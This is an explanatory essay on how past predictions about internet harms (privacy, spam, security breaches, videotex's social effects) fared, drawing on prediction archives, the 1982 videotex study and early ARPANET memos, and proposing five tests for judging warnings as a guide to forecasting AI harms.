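# What failed predictions about internet harms teach about foreseeing AI harms

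## How the internet's future was predicted, and how to judge the predictions

The internet began as ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department's research agency started in 1969 by linking computers at four research centers in California and Utah. It had 213 sites by 1981. In 1990 Tim Berners-Lee, an engineer at the physics laboratory CERN in Geneva, devised the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that runs on top of the internet. In 1993 a team at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that ordinary people could use. Most of that team then left for the company that became Netscape, which launched a commercial browser in October 1994. The US government gave up its ownership of the network's backbone in 1995, and businesses moved in. According to the news site Quartz, the internet had roughly 14 million users in 1993, 361 million in 2000 and more than five billion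 by the mid-2020s.

At every stage of the internet's development, people predicted how it would change society. They included engineers such as Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet, and politicians such as Al Gore, as well as journalists, novelists, scholars, company founders and consultants who called themselves futurists. Many promised better schools and livelier democracy. Others warned of lost privacy, junk messages and a widening gap between people with access and people without. Most of the outcomes are now known, unlike those of artificial intelligence (AI), so the old warnings offer a rare chance to see which forecasting methods worked.

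### Two collections of predictions

Elon University in North Carolina holds the larger of two collections that make such a check possible. Janna Anderson, a professor there, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates and funding from the university and Pew Research. It contains more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Her team listed 200 "Internet personalities", then spent eight months searching for their names in books, newspapers and magazines, and also recorded predictions they found by other people. Elon University does not mark any statement right or wrong, because the team thought it was too soon to tell. It warns that Bill Gates and the MIT professor Nicholas Negroponte are slightly over-represented because each wrote a whole book about the future. Anderson wrote in *Why Predictions Matter* (2005) that some people made these predictions because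 they hoped to profit, and others because they believed society could choose better if it knew what was coming. Elon and Pew later canvassed experts about the internet's next decade.

Book and Frontani gathered the smaller collection, 244 predictive statements, for *Forecasting the Internet* (2002), with the help of twelve Elon students. They drew mostly on *The New York Times* and the technology magazine *Wired*, and concentrated on 1993 to 1995. They called their work a retrospective technology assessment, meaning one that examines what people had expected of a technology. An ordinary technology assessment is a structured study of a technology's likely social effects, made to inform policy.

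Book and Frontani modelled their work on a 1983 study of the telephone by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who had collected 186 predictions spanning 65 years. Pool concluded that the best forecasts came from people who considered both what engineers could build and what customers would pay for. He also sorted predictions into three forms: those that state only how people will use the technology, those that also state how this use will change society, and those that state only the social change. The second form is the most useful for studying harms because it links a consequence to a cause. Book and Frontani found no significant difference in the mix of forms between telephone and internet predictions, though the internet predictions leaned towards statements of use alone.

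Only one of the nine themes in their inventory, security and privacy, concerns harms. The appendix has thirteen entries under headings that suggest a harm (five on security, four on spam, two on privacy and two on censorship), about one in twenty of the total. Even that number overstates how much attention the press of the time paid to harms. Seven of the thirteen come from the reporter Peter Lewis, writing in May 1994 about advertisers on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. One engineer's fear that people would use spam-blocking tools to silence unpopular opinions appears twice because two newspapers printed it.

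More warnings appear under other headings. Several people foresaw a split between the "information-rich and information-poor". Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, worried in 1993 that networks would foster addiction to "electronic narcotics", and the writer Fred Hapgood expected people to spend more time with fewer others. John Perry Barlow, a campaigner for online freedom, warned of a government able to log every call and e-mail.

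Other harms rarely appear in the entries. No entry describes people deliberately spreading falsehoods to sway others; the closest is a remark by the futurist Paul Saffo that viewers would stop trusting video. The dominance of a few companies comes up mainly when someone dismisses it, as Netscape's Marc Andreessen did: "No single company will control everything." Software that picks what a person reads appears as a convenience, as when the novelist Michael Crichton looked forward to artificial agents that would assemble a front page to suit his interests.

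Some people may still have thought of these things, because a sample drawn from the press records only what was prominent. A conference paper or an economist's model could contain a good deal that *Wired* never printed. The press also selects its forecasters by standing, which is a poor guide to skill. Book and Frontani cite research in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts to anticipate a technology's success.

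### Five tests for a warning

Book and Frontani declined to grade their predictions, on the ground that the wording of most made them impossible to measure. A few do carry numbers. Negroponte guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000, and Cerf said 300 million by the end of the decade, which was much closer to the 361 million that Quartz reports. Warnings of harm seldom come with a number or a date. They can still be right in one respect and wrong in another, and five tests pull the respects apart:

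1. Harm named. Did the forecaster describe the harm that later occurred, precisely enough to tell it from other harms?
2. Cause right. Did the forecaster identify what would bring it about?
3. Size and timing right. Was the harm about as large as predicted, and did it come about when predicted?
4. Warning reached people who could act. Did it get to those with the power to change the technology, the rules or the way people used it?
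5. Action taken. Did those people do anything that bore on the harm?

In May 1994 Tony Rutkowski, a lawyer and engineer who was executive director of the Internet Society, told *The New York Times* that if spamming became widespread "it will destroy the Network". He reasoned that the internet let anyone copy and send messages on a massive scale, and that the system would buckle if everybody did. He named the harm, and cheap mass copying was a large part of the cause. He was wrong about the size of the harm, because spam became widespread and the network survived. His timing can't be graded because he gave no date. The warning reached people who could act, because Rutkowski led an organization close to the network's engineers and a national newspaper printed his words. The fifth test needs evidence from outside the quotation. By 2002 Book and Frontani could write that spam was controllable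 "at some level", so someone had done something about it, but that doesn't show whether they acted early enough or in the right place.

The same newspaper article shows why the third and fifth tests have to be applied together. Neil Guy, a Usenet user at a Canadian university, also expected the abuse to grow exponentially, but he said people would install controls to prevent a collapse. If Guy was right about the controls, one reason the collapse Rutkowski predicted didn't happen may be that engineers saw it coming.

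A false alarm is a predicted harm that did not occur, or was far smaller than predicted, without anyone having prevented it. A prevented harm is one that did not occur because people acted on the warning. The outcomes look the same, so telling them apart takes evidence of what people did and some reason to think it was enough. A miss is a harm that occurred without the forecasters in question having named it. It matters which forecasters are meant, because a harm that newspapers missed may have been common knowledge among engineers. A warning was ignored if forecasters named a harm that later occurred, and the people who could have acted heard them and did nothing. Better forecasting helps with misses but not with ignored warnings.

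### Knowing how it turned out

Anyone applying these tests today already knows how the predictions turned out, and that knowledge distorts their judgment through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a patient who sues her doctor for missing a tumor on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second doctor, who has a later X-ray on which the tumor is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have seen it.

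Psychologists measure hindsight bias in two ways. In one, they ask people to estimate the odds of an event, then ask them to recall their estimates after it has happened. In the other, they tell one group the outcome, ask its members to disregard it, and compare their estimates with those of a group that was not told. Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments in 1975. Attempts to repeat them have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failures, one of them from 2025. But Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers that featured the bias, across medicine, law, politics and business, so the evidence for the general tendency does not depend on one experiment. Its strength in a given setting is less certain.

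Roese and Vohs distinguish three levels of hindsight bias. People misremember their own forecasts ("I said it would happen"), they come to see the outcome as inevitable ("It had to happen"), and they believe they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). A dated archive like Elon University's solves the first problem, because nobody has to rely on memory, but it does little about the other two.

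Predictions about privacy are a good exercise in judging forecasts. The lawyer Stewart Baker wrote in *Wired* in 1994 that the biggest threats to privacy would come from "what we reveal willingly". That seems obvious after the growth of social media, but a year later the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in his book *Silicon Snake Oil* that privacy would be safe, "as it always has been", because of obscurity and the high cost of digging up information about people. The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) rightly lists this among his failures, but it was a fair account of how privacy had worked until then. A reader in 1995 would have needed some argument about the falling cost of search and storage to choose Baker's prediction over Stoll's.

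Looking for the rival view is close to the remedy for hindsight bias that Roese and Vohs recommend, which is to work out other explanations for what happened. Otherwise, people tie a known outcome to a single cause, and a better story makes the bias stronger. Roese and Vohs regard hindsight as the right basis for present and future decisions, but as a source of error when it is used to judge people who could not have had it. The bias is also a problem for forecasters. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who see the past as free of surprises may meet many in the future.

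### One good quotation among thousands

The other trap is mistaking luck for foresight, since some predictions in a large collection will come true by chance. If each of the 4,200 statements in Elon's database had a one in a hundred chance of matching later events by luck, about 42 would match, enough to fill a magazine article about forgotten forecasters who were right. The real chance is probably higher, because most of these predictions are loosely worded.

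*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one, while a forecaster who overreacts to signals predicts them often. Suppose that 20 of 100 forecasters predict an upheaval in three years out of ten, whatever the evidence. The other 80 are so cautious that each predicts only one in twenty of the upheavals that happen. In a year when an upheaval comes, about six of the reckless forecasters and four of the cautious ones will have predicted it, so most of those celebrated for being right will have ignored the evidence.

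Denrell and Fang found the pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the economic forecasts that *The Wall Street Journal* collects from professionals. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that, over three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts, the experts with big wins against the consensus had the worst records overall. Those forecasts were repeated and numerical, while most internet predictions were one-off and verbal, so the result is a reason for caution about internet predictions but can't be used to measure their reliability.

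Stoll is the standard example. He had been online for two decades and was known for catching a hacker. In February 1995, *Newsweek* published his attack on internet hype under the headline "The Internet? Bah!" The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints it. Stoll scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. He also mocked the promise of online airline tickets, pointing out that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the entire internet did in a month. He added that the internet lacked salespeople and a trustworthy way to send money. Amazon opened its online bookstore that July. Stoll later cheerfully conceded the point ("Wrong? Yep.").

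People now admiringly quote the article's passage on Usenet, where Stoll wrote that every voice could be heard cheaply and instantly, and that the result was a cacophony with "handles, harassment, and anonymous threats". Quartz's *In 1995, this astronomer predicted the Internet's greatest failure* (2017) calls many of his predictions and criticisms "spot on" and suggests that the passage could apply to Twitter without changing a character. It could, but Stoll was describing what he saw on Usenet in 1995. The 1995 Blog draws the more modest lesson that the internet has been loud for a long time. On the five tests, Stoll named the harm and identified part of its cause, the absence of editors. He did not foresee its size, and could hardly have done so while arguing that the whole internet was oversold.

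People's reading of the article depends a good deal on when they read it. Book and Frontani's appendix has three extracts from it, all about things the internet would not do and none about harassment. In 2002, with online shopping established, Stoll was known for being wrong about commerce. Fifteen years later, with Twitter in the news, Quartz treated the same two-page article as prophetic. Classification also affects what people find. Elon University files Stoll's complaint that networks isolate people from one another under the topic "economic structures" and the subtopic "shopping", where someone counting warnings about loneliness would not think to look.

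Insofar as Stoll had a method, it was to look closely at the network of 1995 and assume that it would stay much the same. This led him to predict harassment, which already existed, but also to predict that privacy would be safe and, in *Silicon Snake Oil*, that video on demand would "remain a dream". Judging a method fairly means counting everything it predicted, which requires a document that explains how the forecasters worked and lists all their predictions together, such as a 1982 study of home information services.

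## The 1982 videotex study, which had the wrong technology and many of the right effects

The Institute for the Future (IFTF), a private research organization in Menlo Park, California, conducted the videotex study for the US National Science Foundation. Its researchers published the results as a 314-page book, *Teletext and videotex in the United States* (Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues, 1982). The book covered two ways to show pages of text and simple graphics on a home television. Teletext sent pages one way, "piggy-back" on an ordinary television broadcast (Library Systems Newsletter, *Videotex or teletext?*, 1982). Videotex used a two-way connection to a central computer, over a telephone line or cable, so a household could send a message, pay a bill or order goods. The British Post Office launched the first videotex service, Prestel, in 1979.

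The team also used "videotex" more broadly, for "the class of systems that provide electronic information to the home". Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex interest remains high* (1982), which puts the cost of the study at $226,000, says this included CompuServe and The Source, which people dialed from personal computers. This broader definition affects how accurate the forecast is judged to be.

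The study was a technology assessment, and the team prepared it in stages. IFTF's catalogue lists a background report from May 1981 and a policy workshop on technical standards a month later. The finished book combined market estimates, a review of policy issues and a scenario of life in an American home in 1998. In the scenario, the family works, studies and shops at terminals around the house, and a computer orders two rolls of paper towels every week. The team looked for unplanned side effects, which it called "transformative effects". Its precedents were television, whose makers never set out to change children's psychology, and the car, which had even changed the design of hospital emergency rooms.

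### What the team predicted, and what happened

HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982), a computer mailing list, preserves the *New York Times* wire story about the study, and Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* quotes the book at length. Between them they give these predictions:

| Prediction in 1982 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Two-way videotex in 40 percent of US households by 2000 | Videotex failed, but the internet reached about that share of homes |
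| The speed of adoption depends mainly on advertisers, whose money makes the service cheaper | Households paid for their own computers and connections in the 1990s; advertising came to pay for much of what they used |
| Systems carry information about a household's preferences and behavior out of the home | Happened, on a very large scale |
| People get news only on the topics they choose, and publishers no longer need variety or objectivity | Custom news became normal; whether it divided people is a separate question |
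| New dangers of manipulation for political or economic gain | Happened, though the prediction was vague |
| Much more information work at home, outside fixed hours | Happened, but on a mass scale only from 2020 |
| Voters write their own electronic slates, "maybe hundreds of them", which might end the two-party system | Did not happen |
| Regular electronic referenda on routine matters | Did not happen |

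Sources disagree about the 40 percent figure. In the wire story, it refers to two-way videotex at the end of the century, but *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (Walton, 1982) reported that close to 40 percent of households could be using one-way teletext by the early 1990s. If the wire story is right, the forecast failed completely for videotex in the narrow sense of a terminal wired to a television set. It was almost exact under the team's broad definition, because a US Commerce Department survey found internet access in 41.5 percent of households in August 2000. Some of that accuracy was luck, because the team expected households to connect through a different machine, and its errors about price and equipment happened to cancel out by 2000.

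The scenario itself was less precise, describing videotex in 1998 as something that might not be in every home but was "probably in a neighbor's home". That description is consistent with Pew Research Center's figure of about a quarter of the US population being online that year.

### Lauren Weinstein's objections

Three days after the institute released the study, Lauren Weinstein replied on HUMAN-NETS from the University of California, Los Angeles. Weinstein pointed out that, by the study's headline figure, most homes would *not* have two-way service in 2000. If people came to need such a service for "success", Weinstein argued, it would create a new social division between those who could afford it and those who couldn't.

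The team was counting on advertisers to bring the price down. Weinstein doubted this would work, because advertisers wanted better graphics and longer copy than a screen of 40 characters by 24 lines could hold. Without that subsidy, users would have to pay for what they looked at, and in Britain high prices had already left videotex mostly to businesses. Using the service would also tie up the family's only telephone line. Much of the evidence of demand came from free trials. Weinstein had three teletext magazines at home for free and thought an average consumer would not pay for them.

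Roger W. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979) had already raised similar doubts about the trials. It warned that a "striking number" of new telecommunication services, including the US Picturephone, had failed in the market after field trials. It blamed this partly on nearly all the ideas coming from suppliers rather than customers.

The newspaper companies then ran the experiment at their own expense. Times Mirror, which owned the *Los Angeles Times*, began testing a service called Gateway in 300 Californian households in 1982. Its managing editor described the results in AJR's *The Videotex Debacle* (1994), and they match Weinstein's list closely:

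- The test households paid nothing, so much of the research "turned out to be of dubious value".
- Advertisers were reluctant to spend much. When they did buy space, their logos took so long to load that subscribers were furious.
- Some subscribers ran up bills of more than $50 a month and cancelled.
- The tied-up telephone was a major complaint.

Roughly 60 percent of Gateway's subscribers left every month. It ended with about 3,000 subscribers and 45 advertisers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Times Mirror to End Its Gateway Videotex Service*. Viewtron, which the newspaper group Knight-Ridder and AT&T launched in Miami in October 1983, did no better. Customers first had to buy a $600 to $900 terminal that had no other use, according to Poynter (2003). Viewtron had 2,700 subscribers after a year, and Knight-Ridder closed it in March 1986 after spending more than $50 million.

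Weinstein was also right about two-way cable. He noted that most users of QUBE, an interactive cable system in Columbus, Ohio, just wanted films and sports. Five years later, Laudon (1987), in *The Wired Society*, described two-way cable systems as uneconomic and "virtually collapsing".

So Weinstein forecast the 1980s much better than the institute did. His point about advertisers has held up worst, since advertising now pays for most search engines and social networks. But he had based it on the poor displays of the time, and it stopped applying when displays improved.

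He objected to the service's price and quality, which leaves open whether people wanted what it did. Some evidence suggests they did. Viewtron was selling software to owners of personal computers by 1985, and Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986) reports that its subscribers rose from about 3,000 to more than 20,000 in the last six months, though it still made no profit. In France, the government gave the equipment away. *Videotex*, a history from the mid-1990s, reports that the French service, Minitel, caught on fast, and that its most popular feature was an electronic telephone directory. Britain's Prestel, which customers had to pay for, closed in 1993.

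### Forecasting from functions and finance

The team was wrong about the technology but right about much of what followed, because most of its correct predictions depend on only three features of a service: information travels both ways, users choose what they see, and advertisers help to pay.

The flow of data out of the home is one example. A central computer can't send a household a page until the household requests it, and a computer that receives requests can store them. Gateway's computer did so from the first trial, recording what each family member looked at and for how long. Advertisers will pay for such records because they help identify likely buyers. This argument doesn't depend on a television set or a 40-character line, so it applied equally well to a web browser on a personal computer, and later to a phone.

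The prediction about news follows similar reasoning. A printed newspaper has to suit all its readers at once, so it has a commercial reason to cover many subjects and avoid offending half of them. If each household can have its own edition, that reason disappears. The reasoning about home working is even simpler, because a programmer or data analyst with a two-way link to the office can do the job from anywhere.

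A forecaster using this method asks what a service does and who will pay for it, without specifying the equipment. The method predicts dates poorly, because they depend on what the equipment costs and how many people have it. In 1986 American homes had some 12 million personal computers, but only about a million of their owners had the modem needed to connect one to a telephone line. The consultants Booz Allen & Hamilton expected electronic retailing to be worth $50 billion to $60 billion by the mid-1990s. Poynter calls videotex the "right idea; wrong decade" and notes that US online retail took until about 2003 to reach $70 billion.

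The method also fails when an effect requires another institution to change. Networks did make it easier for voters to find one another and organize, as the team expected. But most American elections have a single winner, so voters who scatter among hundreds of slates lose to those who unite behind one of two parties. Easier communication doesn't change that. Baran had already cautioned in *On the Impact of the New Communications Media upon Social Values* that communications technology was "only one factor" among many changing society. The mistake still appears in Elon University's collection from the early 1990s, which includes James Snider's suggestion that the party system "could be abolished" because television had weakened the parties and new media would weaken them further.

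### Paul Baran's survey of demand

Paul Baran co-invented packet switching, the technique the internet uses to send data in small blocks, and co-founded IFTF. In 1970 he and Andrew Lipinski carried out a large study there of future telecommunication services, for which AT&T paid about $250,000, according to Roger W. Hough and Associates. In December 1971 Baran wrote a report on the home market. The study was a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Baran and Lipinski listed thirty services that seemed sensible to them, and the panel's responses supplied a market estimate for each one.

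The list includes shopping from store catalogs, banking, ticket reservations, films from a video library, messages between households, paid work at home and a "dedicated newspaper" whose organization the user sets in advance. When Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011) published it after Baran's death, one reader scored it "30 of 30". Another objected, more accurately, that the uses of a new technology are fairly easy to predict and that the hard part is predicting its effects on everything else.

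The market forecast went wrong quickly. Baran's *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975) reported the survey's estimate that the industry would start in about 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year. In the second part, subtitled "Impasse", Baran admitted that almost nothing had happened in the four years since the survey. He blamed missing standards, among other things, and still thought the services could arrive between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s. He also saw an economic problem in that the total market looked large but the monthly revenue from each household would be low.

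Roger W. Hough and Associates doubted that the Delphi technique was very useful for forecasting new services. One weakness is that a panel mostly judges what the organizers give it. The list of thirty services includes a legal directory and a weather bureau but no games, which were the most lucrative service on Prestel by May 1979. The listed services let users receive information, make purchases and exchange private messages, but not publish anything to strangers.

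The most telling entry for the study of harms is number 11, "mass mail and direct advertising mail", which says that larger pages and color may be necessary to attract the recipient's attention. This fairly describes junk e-mail, but presents it as a service with a market. The dedicated newspaper is also presented only as a convenience. Eleven years later, researchers at the same institute looked at much the same functions and saw surveillance, manipulation and the end of any need for objective news. The later team had no better technology to go on, since both teams backed systems that failed to sell, but it was making a technology assessment and so had to consider consequences as well as sales.

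### The warnings under the five tests

The team's warning about manipulation was too vague. They warned of "manipulation or social engineering, either for political or economic gain", which would cover almost any later abuse from fraud to propaganda. They attributed it to the "complexity and sophistication" of the systems, which doesn't explain who would manipulate whom, or how. A regulator who took the warning seriously in 1982 would not have known what to do about it.

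The privacy warning was much better. The team described the harm precisely, as a stream of information leaving the home about "the preferences and behavior of its occupants", and identified two-way systems as the cause. It did not estimate the size of the harm, so the third test only partly applies, but a reader who expected the problem to be real by 1998 would have been roughly right. The warning also came true for television. TV Technology's *Is ITV the Next I-Spy?* covers a later study of set-top boxes that let companies build profiles of viewers and aim personalized advertising at them.

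The warning also reached people who could act on it. A federal agency had paid for the work, a national newspaper's wire service carried the passage on privacy, and members of the team prepared a paper for an industry conference in New York that month, which drew an estimated 1,000 people. In November 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *An invasion of privacy; Home computers, cable TV* had already given the industry the same warning, that the new home media would send information out of the home as well as into it. It described the dangers as "largely unrecognized" and accused the cable industry of playing them down.

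The Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984 required US cable companies to tell subscribers what personal information they collected, and restricted what they could collect or disclose without consent. It is unclear whether the institute's study influenced the law. The law directly addressed the harm, but only for cable operators, although the team had traced the danger to two-way communication, which any network could provide. It did not cover Viewtron and Gateway, which used telephone lines, or the websites that began collecting the same kind of information a decade later. The Council of Europe's *New technologies* (1989) examined data protection in interactive media and possible solutions.

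## Spam and insecure networks, which were foreseen and left alone

The videotex team could only hope that someone in Congress or the cable industry would act on its privacy warning. The computer engineers who first warned of junk mail and break-ins on computer networks had a better audience. They were writing for other computer engineers, some of whom were building those networks, but much of what they warned about happened anyway.

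### Willis Ware's advice to expect intruders

By 1967, some universities and companies had computers that many people used at once through remote terminals. In April of that year, two years before ARPANET, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation chaired a session on their security risks at a computing conference in Atlantic City. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967), he told the audience to expect deliberate break-ins even on computers without military secrets, because private information "will always have some value to an outside party".

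Ware went through the system part by part. A wiretapper could listen to the lines, and an eavesdropper could pick up radiation from the processor. An operator could replace the program that kept users apart with one that had no protections. A maintenance engineer looking for a fault might learn enough to bypass the safeguards. Even a careful business had to trust that the manufacturer had not left itself a secret way in. Ware also disliked the permanent passwords that some universities gave their users, because an outsider could easily discover one and reuse it.

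Ware thought military and civilian systems differed most in their users. People who handle classified information are trained and answer to one authority that can punish them, so a designer can count on their cooperation. A network that serves many companies may have no common authority, and there "one cannot exploit the good will of users". Ware also expected networks to become international, and asked whether a foreign government might some day use its professionals against them.

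He was less sure how large the harm would be. He thought industrial espionage against computers might be less serious than the military kind, though a resourceful individual could be as great a threat as an organization. He expected the owners of private files to settle for fairly simple protection, because outsiders and owners would each spend only what the information was worth to them. In a companion paper, *System Implications of Information Privacy*, Petersen and Turn (1967) thought engineers could build systems in which the cost of protection was proportional to the amount the owner wanted.

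This calculation works if the owner bears the whole loss, but it leaves out the people whose details are in a company's files. It also leaves out everyone an intruder can reach through a badly protected machine on a network, an omission that came to matter a great deal.

The Defense Department did act on computer security. In the late 1960s Ware chaired a committee on the subject for the department's science board, and Ware (2000), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, credited the committee's report with launching the field inside the department and eventually outside it. But the report stayed secret for nine years, until RAND republished it in 1979, and in the meantime civilian engineers without a clearance had only the conference papers.

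### Jon Postel's memo on junk mail

ARPANET's engineers worked out technical questions in a numbered series of memos known as Requests for Comments, or RFCs. Word to the Wise's *Email History through RFCs* (2014) traces electronic junk mail back to an RFC of October 1973, the earliest mention its author had seen. Another memo, from July 1974, discussed how to be sure that a message came from its supposed sender. In November 1975 Postel (1975), in *On the Junk Mail Problem*, explained in about a page why a computer on the network could not protect itself from unwanted messages:

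1. Each computer, or "host", was connected to the network through a small switching machine called an IMP (Interface Message Processor), which passed on the messages addressed to that host.
2. The rules for exchanges between a host and its IMP gave the host no way to refuse messages from one source while accepting them from others.
3. A host that wanted any messages therefore had to read all of them and throw away the ones it didn't want.
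4. If another host malfunctioned and sent a flood of messages, the receiving host would spend its processor time on rejecting them, and the traffic would slow the network. The receiving host's ordinary users would lose service.

Postel proposed letting a host send its IMP the instruction "refuse messages from Host X". The IMP would then discard those messages and return a "refused" notice to the sender. A host could count the unwanted messages from each source and issue the instruction whenever the rate passed a threshold. Postel left open which machine should keep the list of refusals. The receiver's IMP could keep it, but the network would still have to carry the unwanted messages that far. It could instead forward the instruction to the sender's IMP, which would discard the messages before they crossed the network.

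In the memo, Postel was mainly worried about faulty machines, though he also included those that were "simply annoying". He mentioned neither advertising nor fraud, so reading the memo as a prediction of spam is a little generous, despite its title. He did identify a large part of the cause, which is that a sender decides what to send while the receiver and the network have to deal with it. CircleID credits him with predicting the local blacklists and limits on sending rates that mail operators later adopted.

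### From a reprimand to the green card advertisement

On May 3, 1978, Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), sent ARPANET users on the west coast an invitation to two product presentations. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* reproduces the message and recounts its history, partly from an interview with Thuerk. DEC took the addresses from the network's printed directory and had someone type them in. The mail program accepted only 320 of them and the rest ended up in the message text, so DEC sent the message again to the people it had missed. CJR's *And that’s the way it was* (2013) counts 393 recipients. Templeton mentions thousands of copies, which is hard to reconcile with the address list.

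A user at the University of Utah complained that the message had shut down his computer system. Thuerk said that only three copies went there and that the disks happened to be nearly full. Postel's threshold would not have helped, because three messages were too few to reach it. A host could have refused all later messages from DEC's machine, but that remedy was better suited to a malfunctioning computer than to a salesman, because the host's users would also have lost their ordinary correspondence with DEC.

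The Defense Communications Agency, which ran ARPANET, relied on a rule instead. It called the mailing a "flagrant violation" because the network was only for official government business, and it phoned Thuerk's boss to complain. Jake Feinler, who ran the network's information center, urged users to deal with the issue themselves or "be saddled with controls that will be a nuisance". Mark Crispin, a user at Stanford, objected to bulk advertising on ARPANET but wouldn't have minded a more technical message from DEC about its products, and he asked where to draw the line.

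Templeton credits the rule with keeping significant spam off the network for years. In *Free Speech and ARPAnet?*, Partridge recalled a sales representative being reprimanded for a similar mailing in 1984, and said he remembered such cases because they were rare. Spam looks like a prevented harm for that period. But the protection depended on restricted membership under a single authority, which Ware had said a commercial network might not have.

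By 1994 businesses were arriving on the internet. In April of that year Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two Arizona lawyers, advertised their help with the US "green card" lottery, a draw for residence permits, on more than 5,000 Usenet discussion groups (counts vary). Users were furious and many complained, but no agency ran Usenet, and Canter and Siegel had no boss whom users could call. In May *The New York Times* published Tony Rutkowski's warning that spam could destroy the network. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 3rd* later put spam at up to 90 percent of all e-mail.

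### The Morris worm

Break-ins followed a similar course, but with a more obvious warning. On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the internet. *Computer Security* (1989), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, states that it "reportedly" infected "up to 6,000" of more than 60,000 connected computers. Both numbers are rough. The program got in through two flaws in widely used software and through careless handling of passwords at some sites, a weakness Ware had pointed out 21 years earlier.

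Experts at the universities removed the worm from most sites within two days. It used up a lot of computing and staff time but apparently did no permanent damage. GAO warned that, with a few changes, the worm could have been destructive or exposed private information.

The next intrusions show more about how people responded to warnings. Intruders entered several computers through a well-known flaw. In one case the vendor had not supplied a fix, and in another the site had not installed the vendor's fix. Each of the internet's 500 or so networks was managed separately, and security was mostly the responsibility of each computer's owner. After the worm, agencies and other groups set up emergency response centers and issued statements on ethics. GAO thought this was not enough and recommended a single group to coordinate security across the internet.

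### The 2004 question about a devastating attack

In the autumn of 2004, Pew and Elon University asked a panel of experts about this danger. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports the answers of 1,286 people, about half of whom had been online before 1993. Experts received invitations by e-mail and passed them on to colleagues, so the sample was not random. One statement in the survey was that within a decade there would be "at least one devastating attack" on either the US power grid or the information network. Sixty-six percent agreed, the highest share for any prediction in the survey, while 11 percent disagreed, 7 percent challenged the statement and 16 percent did not respond.

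Respondents to Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* disagreed about what would count as a "devastating" attack. Simson Garfinkel, a writer on computer security, said such attacks already came every six to twelve months, and asked whether the question meant loss of life. Fred Hapgood said that if "devastating" meant a day without the internet, it would not happen, because the network was too decentralized. Many answers named terrorists as the likely attackers. One anonymous respondent predicted that a virus exploiting an unrepaired flaw would compromise the financial data of millions of people within hours.

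Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* lists cyber attacks that had happened by October 2014. Attackers hit official websites in Georgia during its 2008 war with Russia. Stuxnet, a worm that *The New York Times* attributed to the US and Israeli governments, helped destroy up to a fifth of the centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. A breach at the bank JPMorgan Chase exposed information on 76 million households. The suspects were mostly governments and criminals rather than terrorists. Nothing on the list brought down the internet or the US power grid, so the prediction failed on a strict reading, though on Garfinkel's reading it had already come true before it was made.

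In 2014, Pew and Elon asked about harm over the next decade, which they defined as significant loss of life or damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist at SRI International, replied that the damage would run to billions but would build up slowly, so people would accept it as "just another cost" and companies would have little motive to defend themselves. He was thinking of factories and utilities, but his description fits online crime well. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, with recorded losses of $20.877 billion, up 26 percent from the year before.

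That figure covers only reported losses, and a better-designed network would not have prevented all of them. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) attributes 85 percent of the total to fraud, and a person can lose money to a bogus investment over a secure connection. The $3 billion that IC3 lists under "business email compromise" is closer to the problem of 1974. In this crime, a thief poses by e-mail as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. Reliable checks on senders would stop some of these thefts, but not those in which the thief has taken over a real account.

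Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* reports that many experts in 2004 were also disappointed by the unchecked growth of spam and viruses over the previous decade. Peter Levine, a researcher on civic life, said they were worse than he would have predicted. Another respondent wrote, "We forgot to build the Internet with enough security and economics." "Forgot" isn't quite the right word, since engineers had written about both junk mail and proof of identity by 1975.

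### Why the warnings changed so little

ARPANET's users had good reason to rely on trust in the 1970s. A printed directory could list them all, and a telephone call to an employer was enough to deal with the DEC mailing. Reprogramming every IMP to prevent another such mailing would have been hard to justify.

Stronger protection was also hard to buy. Ware noted that the military had equipment for secure communications and put protection ahead of cost, while civilian users generally couldn't get satisfactory equipment. He wondered whether the central computer could encode its own messages, but then each terminal would have needed special equipment to decode them. Even in 2004, one respondent to the Pew and Elon survey thought that taking correctness seriously would raise the cost of everything to do with computers "perhaps by an order of magnitude", and that only catastrophic attacks could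 change the industry's attitude.

The people who could have prevented the harm were often not the ones who suffered it. DEC's mailing took the company some typing but used the recipients' disk space and time. A university that neglected its passwords in 1988 saved its staff some work and gave the worm a base for attacking other universities. A more accurate forecast would not have changed either decision, because neither DEC nor the university stood to lose much if it came true. A rule could change such decisions, as the Defense Communications Agency showed in 1978, and so could making careless sites or vendors liable for the damage.

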